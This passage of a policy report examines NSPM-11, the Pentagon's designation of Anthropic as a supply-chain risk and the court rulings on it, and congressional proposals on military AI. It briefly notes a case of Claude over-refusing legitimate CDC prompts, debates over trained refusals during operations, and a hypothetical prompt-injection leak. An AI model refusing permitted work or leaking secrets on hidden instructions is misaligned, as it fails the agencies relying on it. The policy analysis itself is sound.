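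A company may still ask for limits like these, and NSPM-11 does not expressly forbid them. But since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic for refusing to agree to that language. In NSPM-11 Trump also ordered agencies to make sure no supplier can switch off or secretly alter a model that troops rely on.

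### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and the Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The two remaining limits did not worry officials at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

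The disagreement started that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

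Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made the Pentagon's demand a general policy. Officials became suspicious when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

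On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

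At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

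### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them. That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it does not work. The other, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

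In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its models, and concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising them. They had also given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

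On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. Lin's temporary order, which covered a different designation, stayed in force, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the refusal undid it. On 25 September, the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

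Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can "manipulate" a product without bad motives. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. He also rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

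Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. A contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product does neither. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

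Lin and Katsas disagreed less about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Katsas did not need to dispute this, because he was concerned about later versions. But every AI company trains later versions, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic stood out because it had refused the Pentagon's terms, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling also matters to other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk.

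### Where matters stand

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Contractors may still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lin's ruling stops the civilian agencies that had carried out Trump's ban from enforcing it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, and no later decision has been found. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three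 major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

The administration has not treated Anthropic consistently. By April, the Pentagon's own National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos, and Amodei was discussing further cooperation with White House officials. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

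### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but its assurance pillar addresses Michael's fear that a supplier could interfere with a model during a war. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system needed for a mission, disable or weaken it, or "materially modify" it.

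The order makes an exception for changes the government knows about and approves, but it is unclear what the exception covers. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify", so it may apply only to modifications. In that case, a company could never have the power to disable a system, even with the government's consent. The White House fact sheet supports a looser reading, as it describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval".

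The difference could matter if an enemy stole a drone carrying a copy of an American model. The Pentagon might want the model's supplier to be able to disable the copy remotely. It could agree to that in advance under the looser reading, but the stricter one would bar it from giving the supplier that power, though it could still build its own shutdown system.

The order applies to what a company is able to do, whatever its intentions. Its effect therefore depends on the kind of limit:

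| Kind of limit | What the supplier can do after the sale | Does the supplier-control clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | Cut off a system during a mission | Yes |
| Filter run by the supplier | Block particular requests | Yes, unless the looser reading is right and the government has approved it |
| New version of the model | Change how the model behaves | Yes, if the change is material; the government must know and approve |
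| Refusals in a version the government has already accepted | Nothing, if it cannot reach the deployed model | Probably not |
| Restriction written into the contract | Complain, seek a legal remedy or decline to renew | Probably not |

### Does it ban limits agreed before a sale?

Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance, Claude Gov's monitoring software might have recorded a risk score, but Anthropic could not have read the score or stopped the analyst.

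The government can reply that a contract may still "prevent use" of a model. If a military lawyer says a contract forbids an operation, the commander may cancel it, just as if the software had stopped working. Michael called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto" for this reason. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception, which a commander under attack would hardly have time to do.

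But the narrower reading fits the text better. The rest of the supplier-control clause is about disabling, degrading and modifying systems, and the phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the White House's memorandum. Nguyen and Horowitz distinguish who controls a deployed system from what it may lawfully do, and Nguyen finds that the clause settles only who controls the system.

In NSPM-11, Trump did not order agencies to end contracts merely because a supplier wants to limit how the government uses its products. Some summaries say he did, including one in which Crowell & Moring told clients that agencies must end contracts with companies that "wish to limit" such use. Officials may apply the memorandum that way, particularly because they must also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could call a usage restriction such a barrier.

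This uncertainty matters less inside the Pentagon because Hegseth's January policy already requires "any lawful use" language, which had to be added by 8 July 2026. The policy does not bind the CIA or the Energy Department, which are outside the Pentagon. Under the narrower reading of NSPM-11, they could still buy a model whose supplier forbids its use for mass surveillance, as long as the supplier could not interfere with the running system.

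### Safety updates and trained refusals

NSPM-11 requires an agency to ensure that a company cannot make a material change to its model without the agency's approval. This prevents a surprise change in the middle of an operation, but a slow approval could leave the agency using a model with a known fault. For example, a company might discover that hidden instructions in a document can make its model leak secrets. Even after training a corrected version, it could not replace the old one until the agency approved the change.

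Requiring government approval for changes was already close to normal practice for Claude on the Pentagon's systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not update a deployed model as ordinary software companies do, and had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested before approving it for use. The order could matter more for a model that runs on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier may be able to change or retire it without the customer's help. NSPM-11 does not define "materially", so an agency would have to decide whether a small security fix needs approval.

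Refusals are harder to classify because companies can train them into the model itself. A refusal can also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC thought the limits were malicious.

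NSPM-11 would probably allow a model's refusals if the agency has tested the model, knows what it refuses and accepts it anyway, because the supplier has not secretly changed anything. If a new version refuses more requests, the supplier would need approval before replacing the old one. An agency might also demand a version without certain refusals, because NSPM-11 requires AI to be "steerable".

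Testing cannot reveal every refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might together justify excluding the company. Under their later reading of the 2018 law, a company that openly trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could be a supply-chain risk even if its contract has no restrictions. An unexpected refusal during a battle could be dangerous, but retraining a model to refuse less could also make it more willing to help someone who misuses it.

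### Ending contracts and granting waivers

As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with NSPM-11's policies. The order also covers subcontractors, which matters because the Pentagon often gets AI models through other companies' products, as it did with Claude.

Trump did not define a pattern of conduct or say how many incidents would make one. A supplier that repeatedly changed a military model without permission would clearly show such a pattern. A company that declined one contract term and offered to help its customer find another supplier would not, because it had neither acted repeatedly nor interfered with a system. Cases in between are hard to judge, partly because most of the policies are instructions to agencies, and it is unclear how a company could violate an instruction addressed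 to someone else.

An agency can terminate a contract for default if the company has failed to do what it promised, and the company may then be liable for the extra cost of a replacement. The agency can also terminate for convenience, without proving fault, but must normally pay for work already done. A company that had only enforced a restriction the government signed would have a strong defence against a claim of default, so the agency would probably terminate for convenience instead. Under Lin's reasoning, the agency still could not do so to punish the company for criticising the government.

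Agency heads may set up a process for waivers lasting up to a year. The grounds include urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. A waiver might therefore let an agency keep studying a powerful model after ending the supplier's main contracts. The agency head must report the waiver within 30 days to the president's science and national security advisers, but does not have to tell Congress or the public.

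No termination or waiver under this part of NSPM-11 has become public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the March designation. But according to Lin's order, the government argued that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Any cancellation in March would also have come three months before NSPM-11.

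### What other companies have agreed to

The Pentagon asked other AI companies for the same freedom, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. They signed after Hegseth had made "any lawful use" the policy, so their contracts probably include that language or were due to add it by July.

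OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and called it "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, so this is weak evidence about how well the arrangement works. But the reported arrangement suggests another way to set limits, which is to accept any lawful use in the contract and rely on software to stop some requests.

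NSPM-11 may restrict OpenAI's filter more than Anthropic's contract terms, because a filter, unlike a contract term, can stop a running model. If OpenAI controls the filter, it has a capability that agencies are supposed to eliminate, or at least approve. If the Pentagon controls the filter, it complies with NSPM-11, but the Pentagon could switch it off.

### Should a supplier have a say?

The government's main argument is that companies lack the democratic authority to limit how it uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Companies can also change their policies for commercial reasons, or adopt restrictions that many citizens would oppose. In his February post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier set its own conditions, officers might need to check several contracts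 before using a system that combined several models.

That is a good reason to let the government refuse a supplier's terms, but it does not show that the government needed to label the supplier a security risk, since it could have bought another model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used supply-chain law over the ordinary procurement process. The Pentagon argued that ordinary methods would not adequately address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin thought existing procurement rules might cover that problem, whereas Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

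The argument about wartime reliability is strongest against remote shutdowns and unannounced changes. No army should depend on a system that a company can disable during a battle, whatever the company's reasons, and NSPM-11 is sensible on that point. The argument is weaker against a restriction that both sides agreed to before the sale, because commanders can plan around it or choose a different model.

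Supplier terms were one of the few limits that officials could not remove on their own. Anthropic's surveillance term did not contain the word "lawful", so it could have prevented an agency from using Claude to find protesters in purchased location data, even if no court had ruled the practice illegal.

But this check was modest, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. It would have had to rely on officials' honesty, a contractor's warning or a leak to learn of a violation. An agency could also have used another company's model for the same search. Having Congress set the limits, as Nguyen proposes, would also answer the objection that private companies should not decide them.

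The Pentagon also loses something if it excludes a leading supplier. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Horowitz asks how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. Other suppliers can replace some of what Claude did. But excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to choose from, even though Trump ordered agencies in the same memorandum to buy from several.

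The dispute may also make other companies less willing to object. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers. If a company's engineers find that a model cannot safely control a weapon, the Pentagon needs them to report it before the weapon is used. Suppliers can still give that warning under an "any lawful use" contract, but they have more reason to keep quiet if officials might treat it as hostility.

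## What can Congress do, and what has it done?

NSM-25 lasted about nineteen months before Trump cancelled it with one sentence. If Congress had put the same rules in a statute, he would have needed both chambers to pass a repeal. Congress has legislated little on military AI. It has required the Pentagon to report certain waivers, and a Senate committee has approved a much larger set of rules, which in early December 2026 was still part of an unfinished defence bill.

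### Powers and limits

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises its spending. A similar act covers the intelligence agencies. Appropriations acts provide the money and can forbid agencies to spend it on a particular activity, usually for a year at a time. Committees can also demand reports and hold hearings.

Lawmakers sometimes restrict funding to get information. One section of the Senate's current defence bill, listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could set a similar condition for the AI governance policy that was due in September.

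Secrecy weakens this oversight. Agencies can put the important part of a report in a classified annex, which members of Congress cannot discuss publicly. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote most of its 2027 bill behind closed doors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Many statutes also let officials waive their requirements. A duty to inform Congress does not help a wrongly flagged traveller unless lawmakers also create a right to sue, as they did for some violations of the Privacy Act.

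### The duty to report weapons waivers

Since December 2025 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress when it waives the rules in Directive 3000.09. This duty comes from the defence act for fiscal year 2026, and the text is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the secretary must send the defence committees a written notice that explains the reason, describes the weapon or technology, and states how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so Hegseth cannot end it by updating the current one.

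The committees may not learn of a waiver until a month after it takes effect, and this section gives them no power to block it. The reporting duty also depends on the directive's rules, so if Hegseth exempted more weapons from senior review, officials would need fewer waivers and would have less to report. His Barrier Removal Board can also set aside the department's own requirements. If the board lifted the senior review, the Pentagon might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and need not be reported.

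Congress partly covered ordinary approvals in the same section. The 2025 defence act already required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the section now requires those reports to include legal reviews.

### Senator Gallego's letter

A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day rewrite of the directive. In the letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An adversary might even trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

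1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, or by AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use such incidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries will manipulate these systems?
4. What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
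5. Has it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how regularly does it do so?
6. Which staff deal with the risk of civilian harm from these weapons and from AI decision-support software, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own?

The following week Gallego told NOTUS that he had not heard back, and no later reply is publicly known. A single senator cannot compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena. The first and last questions were the most useful because they were about software that recommends targets, which the 2023 directive probably does not cover.

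### What the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill 18 to 9 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. Much of the AI text came from bills that senators were already preparing. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee mostly followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added large parts of one by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Republican majority accepted the text. The headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) linked the proposals to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

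The committee was not trying to slow the military down. Reed and Coons's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The committee kept that aim and added limits:

- **Human control.** Staff would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.
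- **Review and testing.** The directive's senior review would become law. The Pentagon's operational testing director would have to make sure systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- **Incident records.** The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- **Bans.** The military could not use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment, or for certain kinds of domestic monitoring.

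Putting the senior review in law would have the clearest effect, because Hegseth could no longer remove it by rewriting the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee also says its rules cover "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities". If the final text keeps that scope, some of the rules could apply to targeting software that does not count as a weapon.

The effect of Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would depend largely on its qualifying words. It requires a way to stop an attack only "when appropriate given system design", and only as far as practicable. That makes sense for a missile that must fly through heavy jamming, because nobody could signal it to stop. But a developer could leave out a stop control and then argue that the design made one inappropriate.

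Kelly was stricter about weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision. The Pentagon could not field one until the testing director had certified it. Testers would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and would have to retest it after any significant software update. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as a duty to ensure that systems work, which may not include the power to block them. The testing director's office faces a two-thirds budget cut, which would make either task hard.

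Under Kelly's plan for incident records, staff would report every case in which software picked a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. If a program repeatedly labelled schools as barracks and officers caught each mistake, the Pentagon would learn of the pattern before an officer missed one. Kelly modelled the system on aviation safety reporting, and his bill would also let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

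Other Democrats wanted to go further. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions, but the committee left out the targeting ban. Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), would set safety requirements that expressly cover semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to prioritise or recommend targets. Elissa Slotkin's March bill would bar the Pentagon from three uses of AI, including domestic mass surveillance, according to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026).

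The committee's surveillance ban is harder to assess because news outlets describe it differently. Bloomberg Tax says it bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS says it bans tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals", which is closer to Biden's old rule. The first version would be much broader and might even affect the software that guards military bases. The Arms Control Association considers the text less specific than the rival Democratic proposals. The precise wording matters because the Pentagon has bought location data.

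### The House version and the stalled bill

The House has focused more on the capacity to test weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, an early draft, proposed regional test centres and a central register of test facilities, including academic and commercial ones. These could ease a shortage of places to test AI, but they would not set the tests a weapon has to pass. No House counterpart to the Senate committee's limits on autonomous weapons has been found, although the House may have added one through the 320 amendments it allowed on the floor.

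The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version for the same reason. The vote to start debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. House Republicans had arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would require stricter voter identification, before sending the bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he received that act.

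The dispute continued into the autumn. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's text rather than one passed by the full Senate. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that Democrats were trying in mid-November to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel. On 17 November, former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass the bill without provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry.

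No final text or presidential signature had been reported by 5 December. The delay is not unusual. The Congressional Research Service calculates that defence acts since fiscal year 1977 have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Negotiators could also drop the AI provisions to reach a deal on other issues.

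The annual defence spending bill was late too. More than six weeks after the fiscal year began, the committee had still not considered its draft, dated 15 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### Which rules would return

| Provision | Status | Rule it would restore or protect | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of weapons waivers | Law | Adds a check on waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Power to block a waiver |
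| Human judgment and senior review | Senate committee | Protects the directive's main safeguards from a rewrite | A definition of "appropriate" |
| Ban on AI nuclear launch decisions | Senate committee | Part of Biden's nuclear ban | AI that informs the president or helps with targeting |
| Limits on domestic monitoring | Senate committee | Part of the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights | Agencies outside the Pentagon and people abroad |
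| Testing and incident records | Senate committee | Part of the old testing and monitoring checks | Most tools unrelated to the use of force |
| Protected reports by operators | Kelly's bill | Part of the Framework's whistleblower protection | Staff outside the Pentagon |

The Senate bill might indirectly restore part of the Biden administration's lost rule on casualty estimates. Software that estimates civilian deaths would have to support human judgment if the bill's phrase "AI capabilities" covers it. Another section would require a report on the Pentagon's progress in reducing civilian harm. Neither provision would clearly restore Biden's requirement to test the software for each well-defined use.

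No provision found in either chamber's bill would restore the limits on using AI to read emotions, infer religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, or make final immigration decisions. Nor would any restore the Framework's bias check, its inventories of high-impact AI or its published waiver totals for the security agencies. The Senate bill has a section on "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs, which might help readers of intelligence reports, but its title does not suggest that it would require a warning label on analysis written entirely by AI.

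These provisions would therefore add few checks on the traveller-screening tool described earlier, which does not use force and mostly scores foreigners. If an agency outside the Pentagon ran the tool, most of them would not apply. An intelligence authorisation act would be a better place for the missing checks.

### Should Congress write the limits into law?

Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved, for different reasons. Nguyen wants lawmakers to decide what counts as unlawful surveillance. He proposes that they fund independent evaluation and enact NSPM-11's main elements, including its surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules "once issued". Companies and the public could then rely on a commitment that the next president could not simply withdraw.

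Horowitz wants Congress to keep watching how the security agencies use AI because he doubts that this White House will respect checks on its power. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by requiring a human to remain central to decisions about the use of force. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for strong limits in the defence bill.

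Nguyen's plan has two weaknesses. A statute that banned only "unlawful" surveillance would repeat existing law, so Congress would have to specify which uses of purchased data it forbids. Enacting Hegseth's revised weapons rules as written would make them permanent even if they were weaker than the old ones, so lawmakers should read them first.

The main argument against legislating is that AI changes too quickly. Senator Rounds has warned that a policy can be out of date within six months, and a statute is harder to correct than a directive. A law that required a particular control or test could keep troops from using a safer design that its drafters had not foreseen. The stalled defence bill shows how an unrelated dispute can delay a correction. Writing policy into law can also preserve choices that a later president regrets, such as the policy to "maximize uses" of AI.

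That is a strong objection to putting error rates or technical designs in a statute. It is much weaker against a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons or a duty to report waivers, since neither depends on how a particular model works. Congress can also revise its own rules fairly quickly when its members agree. It created the reporting duty on lethal autonomous weapons in one year's defence act and expanded it in the next. Congress could sensibly put the bans, the senior review and the reporting duties in law, and leave test methods to the Pentagon while requiring it to show Congress any changes.

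Horowitz also notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. If officials ignored a new AI law, a traveller or protester might have no right to sue, and Congress would have to enforce it by issuing subpoenas or withholding money. Both usually need majority support, which is hard to get when the president's party controls Congress.
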